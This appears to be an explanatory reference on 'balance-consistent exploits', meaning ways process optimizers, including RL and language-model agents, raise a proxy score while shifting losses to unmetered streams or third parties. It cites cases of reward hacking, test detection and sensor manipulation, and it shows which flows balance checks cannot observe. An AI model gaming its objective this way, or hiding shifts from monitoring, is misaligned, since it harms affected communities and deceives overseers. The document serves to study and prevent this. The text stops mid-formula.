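# How AI process optimizers can game an objective while every mass and energy balance closes

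## Process optimizers, their objectives and the balances used to check them

A process optimizer is software that chooses the settings of an industrial or scientific process, such as a refinery, fermenter or boiler house, to improve a numerical score. The settings include temperatures, flow rates and valve positions, and the score is usually based on profit, output or energy use. Such software has existed for decades, but researchers have recently begun to let machine-learning systems, including language models, choose some of the settings.

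An optimizer raises the score it is given, which may not be exactly what the plant's owner wants. It can find a strategy that is physically real and breaks no conservation law, yet moves a loss somewhere the score does not cover. Mass and energy balances, the usual engineering check, miss this because they test only whether material and energy are conserved.

### Streams and balances

A stream is a flow of material or energy into, out of or within a process. A balance is the requirement that what enters a unit equals what leaves it plus what accumulates inside.

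At steady state nothing accumulates, so inflow equals outflow. For example, a distillation column that takes in 100 tonnes an hour and sends 60 out at the top must send 40 out at the bottom. A dynamic balance includes an accumulation term, so a tank that receives 10 tonnes an hour and releases 8 gains 2 tonnes every hour. Energy balances work the same way. Warming one kilogram of water per second by 10 °C takes about 42 kilowatts, so if the heater delivers 50, the other 8 are probably being lost through the walls.

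Chemical reactions add a complication. They conserve total mass, but they use up some substances and make others, so the balance for a single substance needs a term for reaction. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, work with a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate from ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid. For each substance in the reactor they write

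ε·V·dc/dt = Q_in·c_in − Q·c + (1 − ε)·V·ρ·R

The left side is the rate of accumulation, where V is the reactor's volume, ε is the fraction of it that gas fills, and c is the concentration of the substance. The right side contains the amount flowing in, the amount flowing out, and the amount the reaction makes or consumes. Q is the volume of gas flowing per second, ρ is the density of the catalyst, and R is the net reaction rate per kilogram of catalyst. At steady state, the left side is zero.

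Balances let an engineer calculate flows that no meter measures. At the simulated plant's most profitable operating point, fresh feed brings in 17.15 moles of acetic acid per second, and the plant makes 13.13 moles of vinyl acetate per second, using one mole of acid for each. The rest of the acid can leave only through a liquid purge, a side stream that removes material from a recycle loop, so the purge must carry 4.02 moles of acid per second.

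### What the optimizers do

Most large plants have several layers of control. In the bottom layer, simple feedback controllers hold each temperature, pressure or flow at a target value, called its setpoint. Process optimizers mostly work in higher layers and choose the setpoints.

Real-time optimization (RTO) does this with a model of the plant, traditionally a steady-state one. In the common two-step version that Dake and colleagues describe, the software first fits the model's parameters to the latest measurements, then solves for the most profitable setpoints. Despite its name, RTO runs on a scale of hours to days, or when a price changes or something disturbs the plant.

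Model predictive control (MPC) works on a shorter timescale. At each step, the controller uses a dynamic model to predict the next stretch of operation, picks the sequence of moves that best meets its objective, makes the first move, and then repeats the calculation with new measurements. In classical MPC, the objective is mainly to keep the process close to its setpoints. Economic MPC maximizes profit instead, which makes the controller a full process optimizer.

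Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need an explicit model. A learning program tries actions, nearly always on a simulator first, and receives a cost or reward after each one. It uses these results to adjust its policy, the rule that maps the state of the plant to an action. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) write the task as minimizing the expected sum of "stage costs", such as setpoint error or energy use, over a period of time. The controls must stay within their limits, and the plant must stay within its safe region with at least a stated probability. MPC addresses the same problem when a detailed model exists, but it recomputes its answer from the model at every step, while RL learns its policy beforehand.

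RL has not got far in industry, judging by the survey, which reports successes in simulation and a "persistent gap" between them and industrial use. Bloor and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is the amount of trial and error that many RL algorithms need. Exceptions include cooling plant and the acidity control of open-air algae reactors. For the reactors, researchers trained a policy on the records of a conventional controller, then let it run the acidity control and retuned it daily. For processes that engineers understand well, RL fits most naturally in the setpoint layer, according to the survey, with proven controllers underneath to keep the plant stable. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite from an overlapping group, compared common RL algorithms with an MPC controller that served as a model-based ideal, and the learned policies fell short of it.

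Language-model agents are the newest process optimizers, and published work on them is also largely based on simulation. Liang and Groll (2026), in *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, connected an agent to a commercial process simulator so that users can request an analysis or an optimization in plain language. They report oversimplifications and calculation errors, and conclude that an expert still has to supervise the agent. *From Text to Simulation* (2026) has agents lay out a whole process and set its operating parameters. It reports that language models struggle to produce numbers that satisfy all the interdependencies of a chemical process, so its workflow runs each proposal through simulation software and adjusts it based on the feedback. Zeng, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent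 Approach*, had agents built on OpenAI's o3 model choose three temperatures and a pressure drop for a simulated benzene plant. The agents finished in under 20 minutes. An exhaustive search over 10,000 combinations took ten and a half hours but found better settings on every measure.

### How a plant objective is written

All of these methods need a score to optimize, usually product revenue minus the cost of feeds and utilities, subject to constraints. The vinyl acetate benchmark is a good example because Dake and colleagues list every price. The optimizer maximizes revenue from vinyl acetate minus the costs of fresh feed, circulating gas and liquid through the two recycle loops, and treating the purges. The plant model must be at steady state, and each setting must stay between a lower and an upper bound. The constraints also include a minimum production rate, which is set to zero in the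 benchmark.

The flowsheet has 13 streams. Five of them cross the boundary of the plant, and the objective treats them very unevenly. The prices are stylized, in dollars per mole:

| Stream crossing the plant boundary | What it carries | Weight in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh feed | Ethylene, oxygen, acetic acid | −100, −50, −50 |
| Product stream | Vinyl acetate and water | +300 for vinyl acetate, nothing for water |
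| Gas purge | Unreacted gases, carbon dioxide | −30 |
| Liquid purge | Acetic acid | 0 |
| Absorber outlet | Carbon dioxide | No term |

The liquid purge carries 4.02 moles of acid per second. At the feed price, that acid is worth about $201 per second, compared with the plant's total profit of $293 per second. The objective charges for buying the acid but not for anything that happens to it after it leaves the plant. The score would be the same if the owner had to pay a contractor to remove the purge, or if it ran into a river. This simplification is reasonable in a benchmark built to test something else, and it is quite typical.

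Other objectives cover fewer of a plant's costs. *Real-time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Stolte and colleagues) describes a proof of concept at Shell in which an RL agent adjusted 52 settings of a simulated two-stage reactor system with 228 output variables. The reward was the production of one valuable hydrocarbon, minus penalties for breaking limits. Feed was capped, but neither feed nor energy had a price. Some settings that broke a constraint still earned a high reward despite the penalties, so the team added a filter to remove those solutions.

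For the benzene plant, Zeng and colleagues define operating cost as heating plus cooling plus a fixed sum of about 64,000 dollars a year for maintenance, labour and baseline utilities. They note in the supporting text that the gas purge carries off valuable unreacted hydrogen, but no term in the cost formula depends on how much is lost. An agent explained one of its choices by writing that throttling, which means dropping the pressure of a stream across a valve, is essentially "free", and the formula does indeed have no term for the lost pressure itself.

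The omissions have ordinary causes. Companies put good meters on feeds, products and purchased energy, where money changes hands, but a vent or a drain may have no meter at all. Many effects have no market price, and someone has to defend every number that goes into the formula. The optimizer's score is therefore a proxy objective, a stand-in for the true value, which is everything the owner and the affected parties would want counted. People use the proxy because it usually rises and falls with the true value.

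### What a balance check catches

Suppose an optimizer proposes a strategy that appears to yield far more product from the same feed. A sensible engineer starts with a balance check, which tests whether the reported or predicted streams satisfy the mass and energy balances within measurement error. Engineers use statistics to judge how large a gap the meters' errors can explain. The check is easy to run because it requires no theory of the reaction rates and no knowledge of how the optimizer reached its answer. If a strategy fails the check, its stream figures cannot all be correct.

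A balance check can catch errors in the model. A neural network trained purely on plant data has no built-in constraint that makes it conserve mass or energy. Dake and colleagues trained one such network to stand in for the reactor and point out that its structure does not guarantee conservation of mass for any individual substance; it only learns to conserve mass approximately from examples. An optimizer that searches over a model like this may settle on the very settings where the model creates product from nothing. Bugs in hand-written simulators can have the same effect.

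On a running plant, the balance check finds faults in the equipment. If a pipe carrying 100 tonnes an hour splits in two and the meters on the branches read 62 and 45, at least one of the three meters is wrong. If 100 tonnes an hour goes into a vessel, 95 comes out and the level holds steady, there may be a leak or a bypass line missing from the drawings. Gaps can also appear when the equipment is working properly. A laboratory sample from the morning will not match a flow reading from the afternoon, and a slowly filling tank looks like a loss to anyone who assumes steady state.

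The benzene study also contains a yield that looks impossible. The plant converts each molecule of toluene into one molecule of benzene. Fresh toluene arrives at 0.30 moles per second, so the plant cannot produce more than about 9.5 million moles of benzene a year. Yet the best annual yield that Zeng and colleagues report for their agents is 16.4 million moles, and the exhaustive search reached 17.5 million.

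The most likely explanation is that the score measures the flow of benzene at the reactor outlet, not the flow into the product tank. After the reactor, a cooled drum separates liquid from vapour, and the plant recycles 80% of the vapour to the start of the process. All three methods in the comparison (the agents, the exhaustive search and a conventional solver) ran this drum within a tenth of a degree of the highest temperature allowed. In a hotter drum, more benzene stays in the vapour, so more is recycled through the reactor outlet and counted again. The remaining 20% of the vapour leaves as purge, presumably with some benzene in it. Since the conventional methods also ran the drum this hot, the fault is in the score and not in the kind of optimizer.

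A balance check with two lines of arithmetic shows that the reported yield cannot be benzene for sale. But an engineer who checks the simulated plant itself, stream by stream, should find no errors, because the benzene in the loop is real and a plant could run this way.

Building the balances into the model does not help much either. Dake and colleagues also tested models that had the mass balances hard-wired and used a neural network only for the unknown reaction rates. These models reproduced the plant's measurements very closely, but the setpoints they recommended still cost the simulated plant as much as 30% of its attainable profit. The reaction rates were wrong, and the plant did badly even on the score as written. In the benzene plant the score went up, but it is doubtful whether anyone would want the plant run that way. A closed balance shows only that a strategy is physically possible,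 so a bad strategy can still pass the check.

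## What counts as a balance-consistent exploit and what does not

A balance-consistent exploit is a change in how a process runs that meets three conditions:

1. The operation is physically real and satisfies every mass and energy balance.
2. The proxy objective rises.
3. The true value falls.

A balance-consistent exploit belongs to a wider family that AI researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes specification gaming as exploiting the literal reward in a way that departs from the designer's intent. True value is a broader standard than intent because it includes people outside the plant, so it counts costs that a manager may be content to leave to the town.

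### Why the definition needs all three conditions

Suppose a chemical plant removes ammonia from its wastewater before sending the water to the town's treatment works. A column heats the water with steam, and most of the ammonia leaves in the vapour, which the plant burns. In this invented example, 100 kilograms of ammonia enter the column every hour, 95 leave in the vapour and 5 stay in the water. The optimizer's score includes the cost of steam, at $30 a tonne, but not the ammonia that goes down the drain.

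The optimizer cuts the steam by 2 tonnes an hour, which saves $60 an hour. Each hour, 70 kilograms of ammonia now leave in the vapour and 30 in the water, which is 25 more in the water than before. The town spends $4 a kilogram to remove the extra ammonia, or $100 an hour, so the change loses $40 an hour overall. The ammonia balance closes before and after the change. The energy balance does too, since less heat enters with the steam and less leaves with the vapour. This is an exploit, but it would not be if any one of three facts were different.

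If a simulator had reported 70 kilograms in the vapour and still only 5 in the water, 25 kilograms would be missing. That is a software error, and a balance check would reveal it immediately.

If a damaged part in the column let the extra ammonia through while steam use stayed the same, the town would still pay its $100, but the score would not rise. This would be a malfunction that needs repair rather than an exploit, because the objective does not reward it.

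Finally, suppose the treatment works has spare capacity and can remove each extra kilogram for $1. The town then pays $25 an hour and the plant saves $60, for a net gain of $35 an hour. The true value has risen, but every stream and the score are the same as in the exploit, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from plant data alone.

### Compared with what?

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares an optimized policy with a "base policy", the sort of behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. A reasonable proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. The paper sets this threshold because an optimizer that gives a mediocre result has not necessarily hacked anything.

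The natural baseline for a plant is how its operators ran it before. The vinyl acetate models recommended poor setpoints, but by this baseline, missing the best ones was not in itself an exploit.

However, a process optimizer usually changes many settings at once, so it makes more sense to apply the definition to each separable change, with the other changes left in place. Suppose the optimizer at the ammonia plant also improves another unit, with a real gain of $200 an hour. The whole package is then worth $160 an hour more than the old operation, so a comparison of whole policies, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues make, would not count it as an exploit. But the owner could gain another $40 an hour in total value by keeping the improvement and restoring the steam. Where settings interact strongly, engineers may have to judge them as a group.

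### Five things that resemble an exploit

**Errors in a simulator.** In early experiments, Karl Sims used an evolutionary algorithm to breed virtual creatures that could move. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), some swimmers twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the numerical integration built up and gave them "free energy". This exploit is not balance-consistent because the energy balance fails, and no real creature could swim that way.

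On land, the score was average speed over ten seconds. Some creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, which turned the potential energy of their starting height into speed. This is consistent with energy conservation, but the score did not account for the starting height. The fix was to let each creature settle before scoring began.

Neural-network models of a plant can also break the balances. Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher (2026) warn in *PL-KKT-hPINN* that an optimizer may search regions where such a model had little training data. In an engine-design problem in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021), the optimum lay in a region with no training data until the researchers added constraints to prevent this.

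When a model's balances hold but its reaction rates may be wrong, as in the vinyl acetate study, running the plant tests them. If the rates are wrong, the plant will not produce the predicted streams and usually will not reach the predicted score, whereas an exploit does raise the plant's actual score.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, similarly distinguishes flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment. The boundary is fuzzy, as the paper acknowledges, but it is probably clearer in an operating plant, where the physics has no bugs.

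**People have often falsified or steered sensors.** In June 2026, three Texans, including the former chief executive of a testing laboratory, admitted their part in changing wastewater test results. The changes made treatment facilities seem to stay within their permits without reducing the pollution. The false figures covered ammonia, E. coli and phosphorus and went to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a state regulator, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *CEO among those guilty of falsifying wastewater test results* (2026).

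Manipulating a sensor's surroundings is harder to classify, because it involves a real operation. Zheng (2018) reported in *Cities used cannons to improve air quality data* that officials in the Chinese city of Xinyu, under pressure over air-quality assessments, used mist cannons to wash pollutants out of the air around a monitoring station. In Shizuishan, the mist froze on the building under the station and exposed the scheme, according to Zheng's *Frozen water offers evidence of deception* (2018). The air at the sensor probably was cleaner, and every balance still closed as the dust fell to the ground.

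Learning systems can do something similar. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot claw and judged whether it was grasping an object. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so the claw only appeared to be grasping it.

A useful test is whether a second, independent instrument for the same quantity would give the same reading as the first. A monitor a few streets away from the cannon would have given a different reading from the station, and a second camera would have shown what the claw was really doing. At the ammonia plant, a second steam meter would give the same reading as the first, and the missing information is about a different stream.

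**Breaking a stated constraint** is not a balance-consistent exploit, because an exploit obeys every written rule. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) notes that quality and safety limits in chemical processes are often hard constraints, which operation must strictly satisfy. If an optimizer breaks one, an engineer can find the breach by comparing a number with the limit.

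Firms also break limits, or are accused of it. In February 2026, a US court ordered DTE Energy and three subsidiaries to pay $100 million over a coke plant near Detroit. The EPA had alleged that the plant emitted over 3,200 tons of pollution in 2018, against a permitted level of under 2,100, according to CBS News' *DTE Energy ordered to pay $100 million for Clean Air Act violation*. The company plans to appeal and says it kept within its original state permit, so the dispute is about which rule applied.

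A new rule can turn an exploit into a violation. If the town capped the plant's ammonia at 10 kilograms an hour, the steam cut would break the cap. But someone has to think of the cap first, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints only shift the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints.

**Behaving differently under test.** The best-known case is Volkswagen's "defeat device", which was designed by people. The software detected emissions tests and ran the full emissions controls only during them. It used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and barometric pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard. About 590,000 of the vehicles were sold in the United States, according to EPA's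 *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts in 2017.

Test detection can also arise without anyone designing it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment on self-copying programs. The experimenter, Ofria, tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop copying, so they seemed not to replicate at all.

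An exploit works the same way whether or not the plant is being inspected. The ammonia plant sends its 30 kilograms an hour down the drain every day, so an inspector who samples the drain will find them on any visit. Surprise visits are a good defence against defeat devices, but they do not help an inspector who samples the wrong streams.

**A surprising strategy is not an exploit if it is simply better.** In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped win the game, and human players have since adopted the idea. Dharna and colleagues observe that the same optimization process produces both such discoveries and the pathological exploits. An odd-looking strategy is therefore a reason to investigate, but its oddness is little evidence of whether it is an exploit. If cooling software makes the condenser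 water colder than anyone thought worthwhile, an engineer still has to find out what else changed.

### Three forms

Exploits in process plants come in three main forms, depending on how the loss escapes the score.

In the first kind of exploit, the loss moves into an unmeasured stream, such as a vent or drain with no meter. In the second, it moves across an accounting boundary, the line in space or time beyond which the objective does not count effects. That boundary may be the plant fence or the end of the month, as when an optimizer wears out a catalyst whose replacement comes out of the next month's budget. In the third, the optimizer improves a priced quantity by worsening an unpriced one. Good meters do not prevent this, since a plant can measure its carbon dioxide to three significant digits and still give it no weight in the objective.

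These forms roughly match the classification in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). A reward has the wrong *scope* if it covers only part of the relevant space or time. In the paper's example, a city monitors traffic speed only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. *Misweighting* means that the reward counts the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, which is close to a bad price. An *ontological* error replaces the quantity that matters with a different one. In one of the paper's simulations, the reward used average speed instead of commute time, and the learned policy stopped cars from joining a highway, which sped up the traffic already on it but left the stopped cars stuck. The benzene plant's score looks like an ontological error, because it apparently counted benzene at the reactor outlet instead of benzene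 for sale. In the terms used here, it priced the outlet stream but not the stream that the owner could sell.

The forms can overlap, and the ammonia plant shows all three if its drain has no ammonia meter. The lost ammonia enters an unmeasured stream and crosses the fence, and the plant saves steam, which has a price, by losing ammonia, which has none. The forms are still worth naming separately because each needs a different repair. A meter on the drain would reveal the extra 25 kilograms but wouldn't change the score. A price on ammonia would have no effect until someone installed the meter, because there would be no measured quantity to multiply it by. And the owner is unlikely to add the price without first accepting that the town's costs belong in the account.

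### Hard cases

Running a product at or near its specification limit is normally a real gain rather than an exploit. For example, if a solvent may contain up to 0.50% water and operators used to aim for 0.40% to be safe, the optimizer can save steam by moving closer to the limit. The customer receives slightly wetter solvent, but it still meets the specification they agreed to.

Gentler drying can go wrong in two ways. First, if the average sits exactly on the limit and batches scatter evenly around it, about half will fail. With a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, an average of 0.46% leaves only about 2% of batches over the limit. Second, the specification is itself a proxy for what the customer needs. If gentler drying also leaves behind an impurity that the contract doesn't mention because the old operation always removed it, the product may pass every test and still leave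 the customer worse off.

A cooling tower can evaporate more water so that the chillers use less power. Suppose one extra cubic metre saves $10 of electricity and the objective puts no price on water. The change is an exploit in a dry region where that cubic metre is worth $15 to other users. Next to a large river, where the water is worth perhaps $1 to everyone else, the change is good even though the objective ignores water.

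The same issue arose in China. ChinaFile's *Beijing Slams Henan Capital for Using Scarce Fresh Water to Combat Smog* reports that the government in Beijing criticized the city of Zhengzhou for spraying fresh water to fight smog, when the city has one tenth of the national average of water per person. An exploit can go unnoticed when it uses a quantity that has no price in the objective, but a change that uses such a quantity may still be harmless. Whether it is harmless could differ between a wet winter and a dry summer, even for a single tower.

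**An optimizer can move a cost to a contractor who agreed to bear it.** A plant pays a haulier a fixed yearly fee to take away its wet sludge. The optimizer saves the plant $40 a day by running the dewatering press less often. The water left in the sludge raises its weight from 20 to 26 tonnes a day, and each extra tonne costs the haulier $12, or $72 a day.

If the haulier based the fee on the old tonnage, the agreement does not really cover the new one. If the haulier knowingly accepted any amount, nobody has been cheated, but the third condition may still hold. A haulier who expects $72 of extra cost will add it to the fee, and the owner then pays $72 to save $40, which is wasteful even though both agreed to it. At $5 a tonne, the extra haulage would cost $30 and the arrangement would make sense. The haulier also cannot consent on behalf of third parties, such as neighbours of the field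 where the sludge ends up.

### Is it only a badly written objective?

One might object that "exploit" is an unfair word for all these cases, because someone wrote a bad objective and the software optimized it as written.

The definition of an exploit used here requires no intent. It describes an event in the plant, as "leak" does. The first formal definition of reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), doesn't require intent either. Dharna and colleagues note that game-playing agents that piled up points instead of making progress did not know that anyone disapproved. Regulators sometimes take a similar line with people. According to Asia Times, China's environment ministry said of the mist cannons that interfering with air monitoring was illegal "on purpose or not".

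In a plant, an exploit has to be defined by its harmful outcome. Turning down the steam is not on any list of forbidden acts, because operators do it every day for good reasons. A definition based on acts works where a policy can list the forbidden ones. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), for example, which studies AI agents whose work has to pass software tests, counts tampering with the tests as hacking even when the agent's answer is correct.

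The objection is right that responsibility lies with the people who wrote and approved the objective, but it is less helpful for prevention. Experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes, as Dharna and colleagues note, so everyone already tries to follow the advice to "write a better objective".

### What if people dispute the true value?

The other, more difficult objection is that the third condition depends on true value, and people disagree about what a tonne of carbon dioxide or a cleaner river is worth. If nobody can calculate the true value, applying the definition may seem to be just a way of expressing disapproval.

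The disclosure test is a partial answer. The engineers tell everyone concerned what the change moved, how much of it moved and who now bears it. The owner and the people who bear the loss then say whether they still approve of the change.

The ammonia plant would tell the town that it saves $60 an hour by sending the town another 25 kilograms of ammonia. If treatment costs the town $100, the town will refuse, and the plant's $60 saving is too small to cover the bill. If treatment costs $25, the plant can pay the town's bill and keep $35. The plant and the town don't need to agree on the true value, because each only has to know its own costs. Xinyu's mist cannons easily fail the test, because they were useful only while the people reading the data did not know about them.

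In some cases the test gives no answer:

- **The parties know everything and still disagree.** Neighbours may object to a risk that the owner thinks is tiny, and no payment may settle it. Disclosure then shows where the conflict lies, but somebody else has to decide it. Giving every affected person a veto would block many worthwhile changes.
- **The people affected cannot reply.** They may live far downstream, or the harm may arrive in thirty years.
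- **Approval means little.** A haulier who gets most of its income from one plant may accept almost anything.
- **Nobody knows about the shift.** If the loss went into a drain that no one samples, there is nothing to disclose.

In the first three cases, "disputed" is probably the most accurate label for the change, with a statement of who gains and who loses. The fourth case needs measurements before anyone can apply the test.

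## Why mass and energy balances cannot reveal the exploit

Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of feed an hour. It makes 90 tonnes of product, sends 6 tonnes of liquid waste to treatment and releases 4 tonnes of vapour through a vent. Treatment costs €50 a tonne. Venting costs nothing in the optimizer's objective, but each vented tonne does €200 of harm to the people who breathe it.

The optimizer lowers the pressure in one vessel at practically no cost, and 3 tonnes of material an hour now leave as vapour instead of in the waste.

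| Stream | Before (t/h) | After (t/h) | Proxy price (€/t) | True price (€/t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 100 | 100 | −300 | −300 |
| Product | 90 | 90 | +500 | +500 |
| Treated waste | 6 | 3 | −50 | −50 |
| Vent | 4 | 7 | 0 | −200 |

The score rises by €150 an hour, which is the saving on treatment, but the change also causes €600 an hour of extra harm, so the true value falls by €450 an hour. The balance closes before the change (90 + 6 + 4 = 100) and after it (90 + 3 + 7 = 100).

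### The balances as a matrix

An engineer can write all the balances of a plant as one equation, Ax = 0, where the vector x lists the streams. The matrix A has a row for each balance and a column for each stream, with +1 where a stream enters a unit, −1 where it leaves and 0 elsewhere. The plant above has a single balance, so A is the row (1, −1, −1, −1).

The same form covers more complicated plants. In *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, Tamhane and Mah (1985) handle a reaction by adding its rate to the list of unknowns. When nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, for example, that rate enters the nitrogen balance with a coefficient of −1, the hydrogen balance with −3 and the ammonia balance with +2. They treat energy as another component that flows through the network. The form also covers a tank that fills or empties, since the change in its contents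 acts like another stream.

Let d be a change in the streams. If the plant can run both before and after the change, then Ax = 0 and A(x + d) = 0, so Ad = 0 and d is a balance-preserving change. Every honest improvement is such a change, and so, by definition, is every balance-consistent exploit. A balance check multiplies the stream figures by A and checks whether the result is zero, so it gives zero for both. A more careful check could not tell them apart either, because A contains no prices.

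### Which prices leave no room for an exploit?

Let p be the list of proxy prices and v the list of true prices. An exploit is then a change d with

Ad = 0, p·d > 0 and v·d < 0.

Some pairs of price lists allow no such d. Provided that at least one balance-preserving change raises the score, no exploit exists exactly when

v = αp + Aᵀλ, with α ≥ 0.

Here α is a single number and λ has one entry for each balance. The derivation is original to this reference and needs only linear algebra. It is related to Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities.

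To prove one direction, suppose the condition holds and take any d with Ad = 0. Then v·d = α(p·d) + λ·(Ad) = α(p·d), so if d raises the score, it cannot lower the true value.

For the other direction, suppose no exploit exists. Let p₀ and v₀ be the projections of p and v onto the space of balance-preserving changes. Only these parts affect p·d and v·d when Ad = 0, and p₀ is not zero because some balance-preserving change raises the score. Split v₀ into a multiple of p₀ and a remainder w perpendicular to it, so that v₀ = αp₀ + w. If w were not zero, the change d = p₀ − tw would raise the score by |p₀|² and change the true value by α|p₀|² − t|w|². With a large enough t, the true value would fall, making d an exploit, so w must be zero. If α were negative, d = p₀ would also be an exploit, so α must be at least zero. Since w is zero, v − αp is perpendicular to every balance-preserving change.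 It is therefore a combination of the rows of A, so it can be written as Aᵀλ.

The term Aᵀλ adds λ euros for every tonne that enters a unit and subtracts λ euros for every tonne that leaves, so it sums to zero whenever the balance closes. In the four-stream plant, the feed and product prices are already right, which forces α = 1 and λ = 0. The condition would then require a true vent price of zero, but the true price is −€200, so the plant has an exploit.

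However, an objective can price the vent at zero and still be safe. For example, subtracting Aᵀλ from the true prices with λ = 200 gives an objective that charges €500 a tonne for feed, pays €700 for product and €150 for treated waste, and leaves the vent at zero. This works like a deposit on bottles, because the plant pays €200 on each tonne that comes in and gets it back on each tonne that leaves by a metered route. Moving 3 tonnes an hour to the vent now lowers the score by €450, as it should. The other prices may therefore make up for a zero on the vent, but in practice they rarely do, because nobody chose them with the vent in mind.

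The original price list is not far off. An optimizer doesn't pick changes at random, but if it picked among balance-preserving changes that way, with every direction equally likely in tonnes an hour, about 9% of those that raised the score would lower the true value.

Skalse and colleagues proved the closest published result, which concerns reinforcement learning. There, a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, much as a plant's score is a weighted sum of its streams. They call two reward functions "hackable" if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. When every randomized policy is available, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies the same way and those in which one reward is the same for every policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call this standard "clearly too restrictive" as a definition of a reasonable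 proxy. The condition for plants is nearly as strict, and since nobody knows v exactly, almost every real objective will fail it. Failing it is a reason to find out which changes look profitable under one price list but not the other, and how much those changes could cost.

The standard is easier to meet when the optimizer has few options. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans, but one that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. By the same logic, a plant with three fixed recipes may be able to safely use rough prices that would be unsafe in a plant where every valve is adjustable.

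### Limits and nonlinear behaviour

A real plant cannot make every change that the balances allow. The waste stream cannot fall below zero, so at most 6 tonnes an hour can move to the vent, and the vent pipe may be too small even for that. These limits cannot create an exploit where the price condition rules one out, but where the condition fails, they may prevent the plant from carrying out an exploit that the balances allow.

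Nonlinear behaviour, such as the way a mixture boils, narrows the optimizer's choice further. For small changes it acts like extra rows in A, because it ties some streams to others. If the physics fixed the ratio of waste to vent at 3 to 2, the optimizer could no longer swap one for the other. But it could still exploit the objective by taking in 10 more tonnes of feed an hour, with only 6.5 becoming product, 2.1 going to waste treatment and 1.4 to the vent. That would raise the score by €145 an hour and lower the true value by €135.

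### What the engineer can see with different meters

With meters on all four streams, the engineer can see the vent flow rise from 4 to 7 tonnes an hour. The increase does not affect the score, because the objective gives the vent reading zero weight. Someone has to notice the increase and decide that it matters, even though no target depends on it.

If the vent has no meter, the engineer can calculate its flow as 100 − 90 − 3 = 7. The vent is observable, meaning that the meters and the balances determine its value. But the plant has only one balance, and this calculation uses it, so none is left to check the meters. If the waste meter had stuck at 3 while the true flow was still 6, the calculation would also give a vent of 7, and nothing would look wrong. None of the three remaining meters is redundant, meaning that its reading could not be calculated from the other two and the balance.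 *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates*, a US National Academies review of factories' toxic emission reports, points out that nobody can verify a release by subtracting outputs from inputs if the factory calculated its figure the same way.

Suppose the vapour leaves by two unmetered vents, one leading to a flare and one open to the air. The engineer can calculate only their combined flow. If the optimizer moves 3 tonnes an hour from the flare to the open vent, no reading in the plant changes.

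This case follows a general rule about networks, which Mah, Stanley and Downing proved in 1976. In the network, each unit is a node, each stream is a line, and one more node represents the surroundings, where feeds come from and products and vents go. An unmetered stream is unobservable exactly when it lies on a cycle made entirely of unmetered streams, regardless of the direction of flow. The two vents form such a cycle, which runs out of the plant along the flare line and back in along the open vent.

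If an unmetered stream is on a cycle of unmetered streams, the data cannot determine its flow. One can go around the cycle, adding a tonne an hour to each stream that flows in the direction of travel and subtracting it from each that flows the other way. Every node still balances and no meter reading changes. If the stream is on no such cycle, it is the only unmetered stream connecting two parts of the network, so a balance around one part gives its flow.

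A cycle of unmetered streams is easy to miss when it passes through the surroundings. Tamhane and Mah give an example with ten units, ten metered streams and six unmetered ones. Three of the unmetered streams run from the surroundings into one unit, from there to another unit, and back out. These three form a cycle, so none of their flows can be calculated, although on a drawing of the plant alone they look like a path with two loose ends. The other three unmetered streams are observable.

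Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* gives a similar rule for redundancy. A metered stream cannot be checked against the rest if it is the only metered stream on some cycle. In the plant with one unmetered vent, the vent forms such a cycle with each of the other three streams: the feed, the product and the waste.

These rules concern total flow. If engineers also measure the streams' composition, the extra balances can sometimes determine each of two unmetered flows. Spindler notes in *Structural redundancy of data from wastewater treatment systems* that this fails where one pipe splits in two, because both branches carry the same mixture. If the two vents branch off the same pipe, analysing the vapour will not reveal how much goes to each.

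### Data reconciliation

Real meters are never exact, so their readings never quite satisfy the balances. Data reconciliation adjusts the readings until they do. In the standard method, the software looks for the flows x that minimize

Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / σᵢ², subject to Ax = 0,

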